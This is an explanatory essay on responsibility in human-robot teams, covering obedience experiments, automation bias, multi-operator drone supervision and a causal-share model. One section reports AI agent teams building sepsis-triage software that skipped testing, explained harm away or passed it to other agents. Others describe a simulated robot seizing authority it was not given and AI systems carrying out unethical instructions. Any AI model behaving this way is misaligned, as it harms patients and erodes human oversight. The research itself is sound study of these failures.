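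The researchers also argue that both commanders and intermediaries respond less to pain than people who press the shock button themselves. They compared the scans from this study with those of different volunteers from an earlier one. Several brain regions were more active in people who freely chose and pressed than in those who relayed orders or commanded a human, but people who commanded a robot showed no such difference. The researchers also used a more specific measure, a pattern of brain activity that tracks the sight of a body part in pain, and only the intermediaries scored reliably lower on it. The evidence that relaying orders dampens the response to someone's pain is therefore stronger than the evidence that commanding does.

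Both brain analyses left out people who ordered almost no shocks (12 in the scanner study and 11 in the EEG study) because the researchers needed enough shocks to measure a response. Those excluded may have felt the most responsible for the victim.

Unlike the drones in the rescue example, the robot in these studies was a simple device that pressed whichever button the volunteer chose. If people share responsibility with whatever seems to have a mind of its own, they may share some with a machine that gives advice.

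### When the machine gives advice

In a pilot study, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023, *Fire! Do Not Fire!*) had 31 Belgian officer cadets play drone operators. A radar display showed allied troops and, in two thirds of the rounds, an enemy. If the cadets held their fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If they attacked, the enemy would die, but in some rounds the attack also had a 10% to 50% chance, depending on the distance, of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby.

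The cadets could work out which choice would lose fewer allied lives on average. With 20 allies at a 20% risk, an attack would kill an average of four (20 × 0.2), fewer than the five lost by waiting. At a 30% risk the average rises to six, so waiting is better. In one block of rounds, the cadets had only a basic display. In another, the system showed them a scale of the expected losses, and in a third it recommended whether to attack.

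On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their responsibility at an average of 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Their time estimates did not change, and the proportion of attacks showed no statistically reliable change. They chose the option with the lower expected losses 94.1% of the time with the basic display, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Of these three rates, only those for the risk scale and the recommendation differed reliably from each other.

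The cadets therefore felt clearly less responsible when the machine advised them, but decided about as well. This is only partly reassuring, because automation bias is dangerous when recommendations are bad, and the cadets never received a bad one. The system always recommended the choice with the lower expected losses, except in one combination where both choices had equal expected losses, so a cadet who obeyed without thinking would have scored perfectly.

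### Cadets, officers and privates

People who follow orders professionally may react differently from students who do so only in an experiment. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) first compared male civilian students with male first-year officer cadets in Belgium. As in the earlier experiments, the civilians judged the gap before the tone as longer when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The cadets' estimates hardly differed between the two conditions. It made no difference whether the orders came from an army captain in uniform or a scientist in ordinary clothes.

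A second experiment compared 28 first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of training, and 27 privates with similar lengths of service. Like the civilians, the senior cadets gave shorter estimates when they were free to choose than when they were under orders. The estimates of the first-year cadets and privates differed little between the two conditions. An early brain response to the tone that followed each press was strong in the senior cadets and weak in the privates, whether or not they were under orders.

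Caspar and colleagues suggest that living under orders makes free choices feel more like obedience, and that training officers to answer for their own actions and those of their troops reverses this. If so, accountability could strengthen the sense of agency as well as the motive to check. But the experiment compared different men at one point in time rather than following the same men through training. The senior cadets had master's degrees, whereas privates needed only an elementary school certificate. When the men chose freely, senior cadets' time estimates differed reliably from privates' estimates but not from first-year cadets'.

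The researchers found that first-year cadets who stayed had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who later dropped out. A rival explanation, that the army keeps recruits who already have a strong sense of agency, is therefore unlikely.

The scoring is a more serious problem. The researchers measured each man's estimates against his own average because people use the scale differently, but this also removes differences in overall level between people. The scores can show that orders made less difference to first-year cadets than to civilians, but they are weak evidence that the cadets' sense of agency was low in both conditions rather than high in both.

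A later study did not find the same contrast between soldiers and civilians. Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, scanned people who acted as executors and as commanders, sometimes freely and sometimes under orders. Temporal binding was weaker under orders in both roles, and the brain activity linked to it did not differ between military and civilian volunteers after correction for multiple comparisons. The weaker binding under orders does not fit easily with the 2022 EEG study, where commanders who chose freely and intermediaries who relayed orders gave similar time estimates.

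The study compared 19 officer cadets with 24 civilians, according to *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025), a press release from the BIAL Foundation, which funded it. A study with groups this small can easily miss a real difference, so the result is poor evidence that military life has no effect. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, adds in the release that the cadets were training to take responsibility, and that people of low rank who mainly carry out orders might respond differently. Many drone operators are closer to those lower-ranking people than to the cadets.

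### The dispute over temporal binding

Much of the case for a weaker sense of agency depends on the time estimates, and psychologists disagree about what these measure. Early research seemed to show that the gap shrank only when people moved intentionally. But *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* (2014) points to experiments in which it also shrank when people merely watched someone else act. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that recent studies have found a similar shrinkage with no intended action at all, and that any effect of intention is small.

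The main alternative is that temporal binding reflects a belief about cause and effect. People expect an effect to follow soon after its cause. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* describes the brain as combining this expectation with an uncertain impression of when two events happened. In this model, whenever a person believes one event caused the other, the expectation moves their estimate of the interval closer to a typical short gap, even if the movement was involuntary. A person could therefore show strong binding for an act they do not feel responsible for.

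The shock experiments do answer the simpler objection that hearing an instruction, as well as pressing a key, might distort the sense of time of someone under orders. In the second experiment of 2018, executors saw an instruction on their screen in every round, including those where they could ignore it. They still judged the gap as shorter when they were free to choose, at 372 milliseconds against 413. So having a choice does affect the estimates, but perhaps by making people see their key press as more of a cause.

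Salatino's drone task adds to the doubt about whether time estimates measure responsibility. The researchers expected hard choices, where allies might die, to produce the strongest binding, meaning the shortest perceived gap between action and outcome. Instead, the cadets judged the gap to be about 28 milliseconds longer after a hard choice than after an easy one. Machine advice considerably lowered the cadets' ratings of their own responsibility but didn't change their time estimates. A commander who wants to know whether operators feel responsible would learn more by asking them, even though they may give polite answers.

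### Whether the feeling changes what people do

A commander's weaker sense of responsibility matters mainly if it leads to worse decisions. In the first experiment of 2018, people ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.57 out of 60) than they gave as free executors (29.23), which fits the idea that distance makes harm easier. In the second experiment, commanders ordered fewer shocks (31.32) than free executors gave (36.26).

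The commanders had barely changed. The executors were now harsher, although they still rated their responsibility at 83% when free to choose. Caspar and colleagues point out that the victim in the second experiment could not see the commander's instructions and so could not tell who had chosen a shock. Executors may therefore have let the commander take the blame. This explanation came after the fact, but if it is right, executors' behaviour depended more on whether others would know who decided than on how responsible they felt. A record of who ordered what would then be useful in a real chain of command, even if it did not change how responsible anyone felt.

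In the 2022 EEG study, commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks. The correlation was −0.39, so differences in rated responsibility account for about 15% of the variation in shocks. But the volunteers rated their responsibility after each set of rounds, and those who had ordered many shocks had a motive to play down their part. Comparing the same people in different positions is a better test. They felt about ten points more responsible when they commanded a robot instead of a human, but they ordered almost the same number of shocks. Their P3 response was also stronger with the robot, but it had no clear relation to how many shocks a person ordered.

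Experiments on delegation to AI have found much larger changes in behaviour. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, who acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to an AI system. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, about half of the participants stayed honest when they instructed the machine through examples, but only 12% to 16% did when they could set it a general goal.

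These results can be reconciled with the shock experiments. Caspar's robot carried out one exact order at a time, so a volunteer who wanted a shock had to ask for one, but a person who gives an AI system a general goal can leave the dishonest part unsaid. Mission command relies on general goals, so this finding is a concern for anyone who wants to extend it to machines. A human subordinate may also refuse, as some of Caspar's intermediaries did, while in Rahwan's summary, AI systems carried out unethical instructions more often than people did.

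People may also involve a machine because they can share responsibility with it. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI system in dividing money gave the other person less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so the lower payments may partly reflect differences between those who chose it and those who didn't.

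The stakes in these experiments were far lower than on a battlefield or in a collapsed building. The victims in the shock experiments had consented, felt brief and mild pain, and usually swapped places with the person who had ordered it. A typical commander in the 2022 study earned a little over €1 from each set of 60 rounds. Greater harm might make people feel more responsible or give them a stronger reason to distance themselves from it, and the experiments do not show which.

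The orders also differed from real military orders. The experimenter gave no reason for them, and the volunteers had agreed to obey them. Soldiers usually know what an order is for and have a legal duty to refuse one that is criminal. The researchers had hoped to learn whether a strong sense of agency helps people refuse orders, but too few of the men in the 2020 study disobeyed to tell.

The most important gap for operators is that the shock experiments gave volunteers nothing to check, since they all knew exactly what each button would do. The rescue operator who only radios the drones' choice to the crew is in the intermediary's position, and would probably feel less responsible than one who makes the choice. The experiments don't show whether that operator would also be slower to notice the hot metal roof. Testing this would require giving intermediaries a faulty aid and accurate gauges,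 like those in Skitka's flight simulator, and counting how many wrong instructions they passed on.

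## What changes when several operators share many robots?

Two operators of equal rank may supervise the same group of drones. Neither gives the other orders, so neither can say that a superior made the decision, but each can leave a doubtful recommendation for the other to check. Organisations accept the risk that neither will check it because one person can supervise only a limited number of robots.

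### How many robots one person can supervise

A rough estimate of how many robots one operator can handle compares how long a robot can run unattended with how long it then needs a person. If each drone flies alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can serve three others while the first flies, for a total of four. Better autonomy lengthens the time each drone can fly alone, so the operator can handle more of them. The estimate doesn't hold when robots depend on one another. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, cite earlier research in which steering just two robots to push a box together took an operator's full attention.

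The limit also depends on which tasks people still have to do. In earlier experiments by Wang, Lewis and others, people who plotted routes for 12 simulated rescue robots while looking for victims were at or over their limit. People who only watched the video from 12 robots found twice as many victims and reported a much lower workload.

Staffing advice can be far more cautious for real robots than for simulated ones. Cassenti and Schaefer, in *Robotics Operator Manager ACT-R Model and Validation*, cite recommendations from 2006 and 2007 of two people for each ground robot, and three people plus a safety officer for each drone. Robots have since become more autonomous, but part of the difference remains because a simulated collision can't hurt anyone.

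The number of robots may also be a poor measure of an operator's workload. Urban Air Mobility News reports research on drone operations in which communication demands affected operators' workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. Emergencies matter too, because an operator who can comfortably monitor twenty working drones may be unable to cope when three fail at once. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a summary of research at the US Naval Postgraduate School, raises the question of when handling exceptions becomes overwhelming for one person.

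### Fixed robots or one shared pool

Suppose the rescue commander adds a second operator. Each operator could be responsible for ten of the twenty drones, or both could share all twenty and deal with whichever drone needs attention. Researchers call the first design a sector team and the second a pool.

Queueing theory predicts that robots wait less for attention when operators share them than when each operator has a separate group. Suppose requests for attention arrive at random, take a minute on average but vary widely, and keep each of two operators busy 80% of the time. With separate queues, a request waits an average of four minutes. With one shared queue, the average wait falls to about 1.8 minutes, because no request waits for one operator while the other is idle. This calculation leaves out the time operators spend agreeing who will do what.

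In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared the two designs in a simulated rescue. They put 48 people into pairs, most of them strangers, and gave each pair 24 robots that explored on their own. The operators watched the robots' video, looked for victims and marked their positions on a map. In the sector pairs, each person controlled 12 robots and could not see the other's video. In the pool pairs, both people could see and control all 24.

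The designs did not differ significantly in how many victims the pairs found, missed or marked in the wrong place. Pool pairs reported a lower workload: the more heavily loaded partner's rating was lower than in sector pairs, while the other partner's hardly differed. Pool pairs also talked for an average of 178 seconds in a 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds in sector pairs, though some pairs never spoke. Pool pairs that talked more made fewer errors, perhaps because talking helped partners to correct each other, or because careful people talked more.

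Gao and colleagues also built a computer model of the teams, and its results closely matched the experiment's. The model cannot show whether talking prevents errors, because they assumed in building it that operators are more likely to correct an error when they are talking.

The same experiment tested whether a system should suggest that operators switch robots or force them to. In one session the system suggested moving on after 30 seconds with the same robot, in another it moved the operator to a different robot five seconds after the suggestion, and in a third it did neither. Once a victim had appeared on camera, sector operators took an average of 103 seconds to mark the victim with no prompt, 88 seconds with a suggestion they could ignore, and 129 seconds with a forced switch. The forced switch may have interrupted people who were about to finish. Pool operators showed no significant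 difference, perhaps because one partner could start on a new victim while the other was busy.

Wang and colleagues gave 30 pairs of operators a shared pool of 24 robots and let each pair organise itself. For half of the pairs, the robots planned their own routes, while the other pairs had to plot the routes themselves. Some pairs used joint control, with both partners operating all the robots. Others split the robots between them, which recreated sectors inside the pool. The rest were mixed, and the paper describes them in one place as switching between strategies and in another as having one partner lead while the other assisted.

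| Number of pairs | Split control | Mixed | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots planned their own routes | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Operators plotted the routes | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Joint pairs found more victims than split pairs and marked their positions more accurately, but they also let more victims pass out of view unmarked. Much of this difference may come from automatic route planning, which eight of the 11 joint pairs had, compared with three of the 12 split pairs. Automatic route planning raised the average number of victims found from 12.3 to 15.9, improved accuracy and increased missed sightings from 43 to 70, because the robots kept moving and covered more ground.

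In a separate analysis that accounted for route planning, a pair's organisation still affected how many victims it found relative to the area it searched, and joint pairs did best. This is better evidence for sharing, but the pairs had chosen how to work. Partners who understood each other easily may have been more likely both to share the robots and to search well.

Gao's experiment may have shown no advantage for the pool because some pairs split the robots between themselves instead of controlling them jointly, as 12 of Wang's 30 pairs did. This would have hidden any benefit of joint control. Sharing robots also causes confusion. In Wang's shared pools, operators later deleted nearly half of the marks they had placed, compared with about 16% when each operator had their own robots.

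Operators can also divide the work by type of task. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, ten teams of three used nine simulated vehicles to identify unknown contacts and then either drop aid to them or attack them. In one arrangement, each operator specialised. For example, one operator had all the scouting vehicles. In the other, each operator had one vehicle of every type and could handle a contact from start to finish.

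Specialists were faster overall, while all-round operators did better when contacts arrived in bursts. The test statistic reported for the specialists' overall advantage is too small for the reported significance level, so at least one of the numbers is probably a misprint. All-round operators duplicated each other's work more often. They sent more than one vehicle to the same contact an average of 16.65 times per session, against 9.75 for specialists, and tried to start the same task 3.4 times, which specialists never did. In one exchange, two operators claimed the same contact, and the third, who had no authority over either, told them who should take it.

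In a second experiment in the same paper, tools for sharing information reduced duplicated assignments, improved performance and lowered workload. Fixed assignments therefore suit steady, predictable work, especially where operators cannot easily talk, whereas a shared pool suits uneven demand if operators can see what their colleagues have already taken on. Demand is uneven in an earthquake rescue, but bad radio links may make it hard for operators to share that information.

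### Does a second person check?

Two operators should catch more of a machine's mistakes than one. If a single operator misses 31% of the events that the machine fails to announce, two operators who check independently should both miss only about 10% (0.31 × 0.31).

The 31% comes from Skitka's second flight experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, a pilot followed the moving target and pressed all the buttons. A co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

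Adding a second person made no detectable difference to the number of errors. Across all crews, students averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and people working alone, but if the members of each pair had checked independently, pairs would have averaged only about 0.6 omission errors, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected that difference.

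One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A related explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when someone else could act instead. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this in bystanders to emergencies. A co-pilot might watch the gauges less closely because the pilot is watching them, and then say nothing about a red gauge because he assumes the pilot has seen it.

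Skitka's experiment cannot show that either of these happened. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and Cassenti and Schaefer cite an experiment in which even single-digit sums made people worse at controlling one semi-autonomous robot. A co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to tell the pilot in time. Both partners may have missed the same failures because those were hard for anyone to spot.

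Gao's workload results can be explained in two ways for a similar reason. Partners in pools differed more in how many victims each found, and pool operators reported less effort. Gao and colleagues interpret this as backup, with the stronger partner taking on some of the weaker partner's work. Loafing, where one partner relaxes because the other will pick up whatever they miss, would produce much the same results. The two explanations have opposite implications for a commander. An experimenter could distinguish them by planting errors in the robots' output and recording who looked at each one, who noticed it and who spoke up.

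The experiments on accountability offer little help here, because those with students mostly tested people working alone. If a commander tells two operators that they must both justify a decision, both might check it, or each might expect to share the blame with the other.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Recent evidence on how to prevent diffusion of responsibility comes from teams made up entirely of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

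One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That alone averaged $1,080 across all 100 patients, before any other costs. The researchers measured which goal the agents gave up, using the single agent's choice as the standard.

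With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A more capable model therefore did not consistently make the team safer or less safe.

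Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the harm once they found it. Instead they kept to their assigned parts, explained the problem away or left it to another agent. The table gives the results for the sepsis task across all five models. Its last column estimates how much of each gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

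| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole system and authority to change any part of it, including code other agents had written. Combining the lead with a document that set out the safety requirements worked most reliably. The lead alone helped with some models more than others. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety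 of the whole system. Skitka told both members of her crews something similar.

The last column suggests that the lead worked mainly by getting someone to test and repair the software, while the document apparently worked by making agents more cautious within their own parts. These estimates are correlational, and they depend on another Claude model that classified the agents' actions from their records. That model had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly.

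People may not respond as AI agents do. AI agents have no careers to protect, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible obedience to instructions. Researchers could still test the result on human crews by repeating Skitka's experiment with pairs in which one student is named as the checker, free of other work and able to stop a response, and comparing them with pairs who share the duty equally.

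### Who should hand out the work?

When several operators share robots, someone has to decide who does what. Cassenti and Schaefer, of the US Army Research Laboratory, propose a separate officer, the Robotics Operator Manager, who would decide which robots to send and where, and judge the information that came back. The operators would steer the robots and watch their surroundings. This would prevent two operators from claiming the same job, but the manager would have to make the final judgement using only what the operators and the network passed on.

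In the laboratory's test, 16 civilian employees played the manager of a search for hidden explosives along a convoy route. They correctly decided whether to divert the convoy in 61% to 72% of cases, depending on the time and network capacity available, and were more accurate when images arrived without delay. The test shows that people can do the job, but it did not include a team without a manager, so it does not show whether having one improves decisions. Cassenti and Schaefer also suggest that a manager could reduce staffing to fewer than two operators per robot, but the experiment did not vary the number of operators.

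A machine could hand out the work instead. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues asked 24 people to fetch and assemble eight Lego kits with a robot and a human assistant (*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, 2015). Each participant allocated every task in one condition, chose only their own tasks in another, and let the robot allocate everything in a third. The robot always decided the order of the work.

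Allocating the tasks and planning their order took 315 seconds when the participant allocated everything, 108 seconds when they chose only their own tasks and 30 seconds when the robot did it all. Assembly was also fastest under the robot's plan, taking 520 seconds compared with 564 and 582 under the other two arrangements. The whole job therefore took about nine minutes when the robot allocated the tasks and fifteen when the participant did. Participants did the planning only once under each arrangement, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

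Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the tasks, although the researchers had expected people to prefer keeping some control. One participant said comparing everyone's times had been "a headache". A few disagreed, including one who found "something soul-sucking" in taking the thinking away from workers. Others wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it, which resembles management by exception.

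Keeping control also changed how people divided the work. When participants chose their own tasks alongside the robot, they took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. In a second experiment, where a human replaced the robot, participants who chose their own tasks took on about 11% less. Participants trusted and respected the human more than the robot, even though the human secretly used the robot's scheduling program. But greater authority improved people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human.

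These results apply best to routine scheduling, where a computer can find a nearly ideal plan and operators have no need to question it. The robot never proposed a bad plan that a participant could have caught. Rescue operators might let software decide which drone to inspect next but still want to choose between the school and the market themselves.

### When a robot takes authority nobody gave it

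Gombolay's participants knew when the robot was in charge. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) examined what happens when a robot exceeds its authority. Thirty participants each led a simulated rescue with two robots. RescueBot explored by itself, while HelperBot followed orders. The participant controlled HelperBot, so RescueBot had to ask before using it.

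About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to help it clear an obstacle or rescue a victim, and the participant could not intervene. Kroon made the order useful to the mission so that participants would react to the breach of authority rather than a harmful act. Afterwards, RescueBot displayed a promise to do better. One group received only this promise. For the other group, RescueBot also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let the participant forbid it to work with HelperBot.

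Kroon measured trust before the breach, after it and after the attempted repair, and found no significant difference between the two groups. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Trust also doesn't fully measure whether handing back authority works, because a participant might keep distrusting RescueBot but still use the button to make better decisions.

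The participants' comments suggest another reason why the button added little. Participants had expected better communication from the robots and a better shared picture of what everyone on the team was doing. The button gave the leader back the authority to decide, but a leader who does not know why RescueBot took the helper, or where the helper is most needed, lacks the information to use that authority well.

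## How much of the outcome is the operator's doing?

A final say, like the button in Kroon's rescue experiment, changes what happens only if the person sometimes does something the machine would not have done. Douer and Meyer (2018), two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, try to measure that difference in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They calculate how much of what a person and a machine do together comes from the person alone. The result, the operator's causal share, runs from 0 to 1. "Outcome" here means the action taken, such as sending the crew or holding it back, not whether the crew finds anyone alive.

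### Counting what the machine leaves open

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because the result is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

The causal share is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the machine's part, divided by the total uncertainty about the action:

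causal share = H(action | machine) ÷ H(action)

H stands for entropy and the vertical line means "given". The machine's part includes what it measured, concluded and recommended. The operator's share is 0 if this information is enough to work out every action, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

Suppose the drones say "go" for half the buildings and "skip" for the other half, and the operator follows them 90% of the time whichever way they point. The crew then goes to half the buildings (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5), so a person without the drones' log faces the uncertainty of a coin toss, or 1 bit. A person with the log can guess the action correctly nine times in ten. The uncertainty that remains is

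−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits,

which gives the operator a share of 0.47 ÷ 1 = 0.47.

| How often the operator follows the machine | Operator's causal share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

An operator who obeys nine times out of ten still has almost half the share because the drones' log doesn't show which recommendations the operator will reject. Over a long run of decisions, someone using the log to reconstruct what the crew did would need about 47 more yes-or-no answers for every 100 buildings to identify the ten overrides. If the operator obeys 99% of the time, overrides are ten times rarer, and the log provides almost all the information needed.

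The formula assumes that the behavior of both person and machine is stable, so that a long record describes both. Operators who are tired or still learning break this assumption. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles.

### When the machine is much better than the person

Predicting the operator's share of the outcome from the machine's design, before anyone has used it, requires stronger assumptions. The operator must be perfectly rational and know how accurate the machine is. The operator and the machine must rely on unrelated clues, as when the drones measure heat and the operator listens for knocking. The machine must also be set to treat each kind of mistake as being as serious as the operator considers it, and time must never run out.

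Under those assumptions, how much of the outcome is the operator's doing depends mainly on the ratio between the machine's sensitivity and the operator's. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for a real target and that for something that resembles one. With evenly balanced thresholds, a detector with a sensitivity of 1 classifies about 69% of cases correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 about 87%.

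In Douer and Meyer's main example, an autonomous weapon that asks a person before it fires, the operator's share of the outcome drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero beyond three times. A rational operator with poor evidence defers to a machine with good evidence, so the operator adds less as the machine improves. The share is between 40% and 60% when the two are equally good, and between 60% and 80% when they are equally poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

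The operator's share can rise again when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how serious different errors are. For example, a machine may be three times as sensitive as its operator, but built by designers who worried far more about missed targets than the operator does. Once the machine's and operator's decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, the operator's share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, because even an accurate machine gives unhelpful advice if it was designed for different priorities.

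In the model, the operator's share of the outcome is the same under management by consent as under management by exception, because the operator weighs the same information in both cases. This holds only for operators who always answer in time. The Patriot crews, who had ten seconds to answer and confusing displays, fit that condition poorly.

### What people do with a better machine

People are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predictions with the behaviour of 60 students, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students played factory inspectors who had to decide from the height of a rectangle whether an item was sound or defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. An automated aid showed its verdict as a red or green square.

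The researchers changed the overlap so that the heights were informative for half the students and much less so for the rest. Each student worked through 100 items with a good aid and 100 with a poor one, and learned after each item whether they had been right. The researchers then calculated each student's measured share from their actions.

| Student's own information | Aid | Share in theory | Measured share |
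|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The students with poor information and a good aid should almost always have followed the aid. Instead, their own judgment still determined nearly half of the decision, and they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the aid's coloured square.

A second experiment gave 30 students poor information and two good aids. With the aid set to match their priorities, their measured share was 43%, again far above the theoretical 12%. The other aid was set to put avoiding missed defects above almost everything else, so it flagged about 80% of items, half of them wrongly. With that aid, the theoretical share was 73% and the measured share was 85%.

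Across the six conditions in the two experiments, theory and behaviour correlated at 0.98, so the model puts the conditions in roughly the right order. Individual predictions can still be inaccurate, and where the machine was far superior, the measured share was more than three times the predicted one.

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, found the same thing with 30 pairs of students, in which one worked and the other watched. When the students doing the work had poor information and a good aid, their measured share of the outcome was 49%. Their average error rates suggest that they overrode the aid about 15 times in 100, and that only four or five of those overrides were correct. This would have lowered accuracy from about 87 right in 100 for the aid alone to about 81 for student and aid together.

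Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, with people who had poor information thinking they were better judges than they were. They also suggest that people who sense they add nothing may interfere to feel involved, or may stop paying attention. The experiments showed that people interfered but did not test whether they did so to feel involved. Fifty practice items may also have been too few for the students to learn how far to trust the aid.

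The finding that these students intervened too much is compatible with automation bias, because in both cases people adjusted too little to the quality of their own evidence. Skitka's students had gauges that never failed but still obeyed their aid too often, whereas these students obeyed theirs too rarely given how blurred their own evidence was. The frequency of problems probably matters too. Four in ten of the factory's items were defective, and Douer and Meyer expect that when defects are rare, people will become complacent and their share of the outcome will fall.

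The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, those with poor information gave themselves 4.3 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the good one. Average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares, but they depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much the students had contributed. The questions also asked how much they had relied on the aid, so the answers do not show whether they would have accepted blame for a mistake.

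In the paired experiment, the students who watched distinguished less between the two aids than the workers did. They rated the worker's contribution at 4.2 with the poor aid and 3.1 with the good one, while the workers rated their own at 4.5 and 2.5. The watchers sat just behind the worker and saw every item, recommendation and result, so they had much more information than a manager who hears only about a failure.

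### Blame in a dairy

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. Each of its 30 milk containers has a sensor that reports when the container is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk, and an operator who acts on the report ruins the milk.

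At about 144 alerts a day, 99.975% are true. Operators can sometimes remember when they last filled a container, and they estimated they would judge its state correctly 90% of the time. But even when an operator believes the container still has milk, the alert is right 99.775% of the time.

Climbing up to look takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production. If an operator suspects a false alert, checking wastes an average of 748 shekels (0.99775 × 750), while complying loses an average of 11 (0.00225 × 5,040, the usual value of the milk and detergent). An operator who wants to keep costs down should therefore always comply. The sensor then determines every action, so the operator's causal share is zero.

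The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory: an operator, a shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. The operator among the five thought the operator in the incident bore little responsibility, but the other four assigned that person most or all of it.

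In the second incident, the loss was only 2,000 shekels and the alert was more plausible, because hours had passed since anyone filled the container. The supervisor and the two managers held the operator only partly responsible this time, but the production worker judged the operator as severely as before. Because both the loss and the plausibility of the alert had changed, it is unclear which of them made the supervisor and managers more lenient.

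In the third incident, an operator doubted a true alert and climbed up to check, which delayed production. Most of the five thought checking was right, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the loss of 750 shekels. An operator in this factory could therefore be blamed both for obeying the machine and for doubting it, much as Woods feared.

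Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal because five people are too few to support a general claim. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger study of observers, who judged a human to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than an AI system that made the same decision.

The managers' argument was also stronger than the model reflects, because the calculation compares obeying the alert with climbing the ladder and leaves out a quick call. In the first incident, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier and was briefly out of the room, and the managers faulted the operator for not asking. But calling about every alert would pay only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels (0.00025 × 5,040). A screen that showed when someone last filled each container would have been a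 better remedy and would have given the operator something to contribute.

### What the share leaves out

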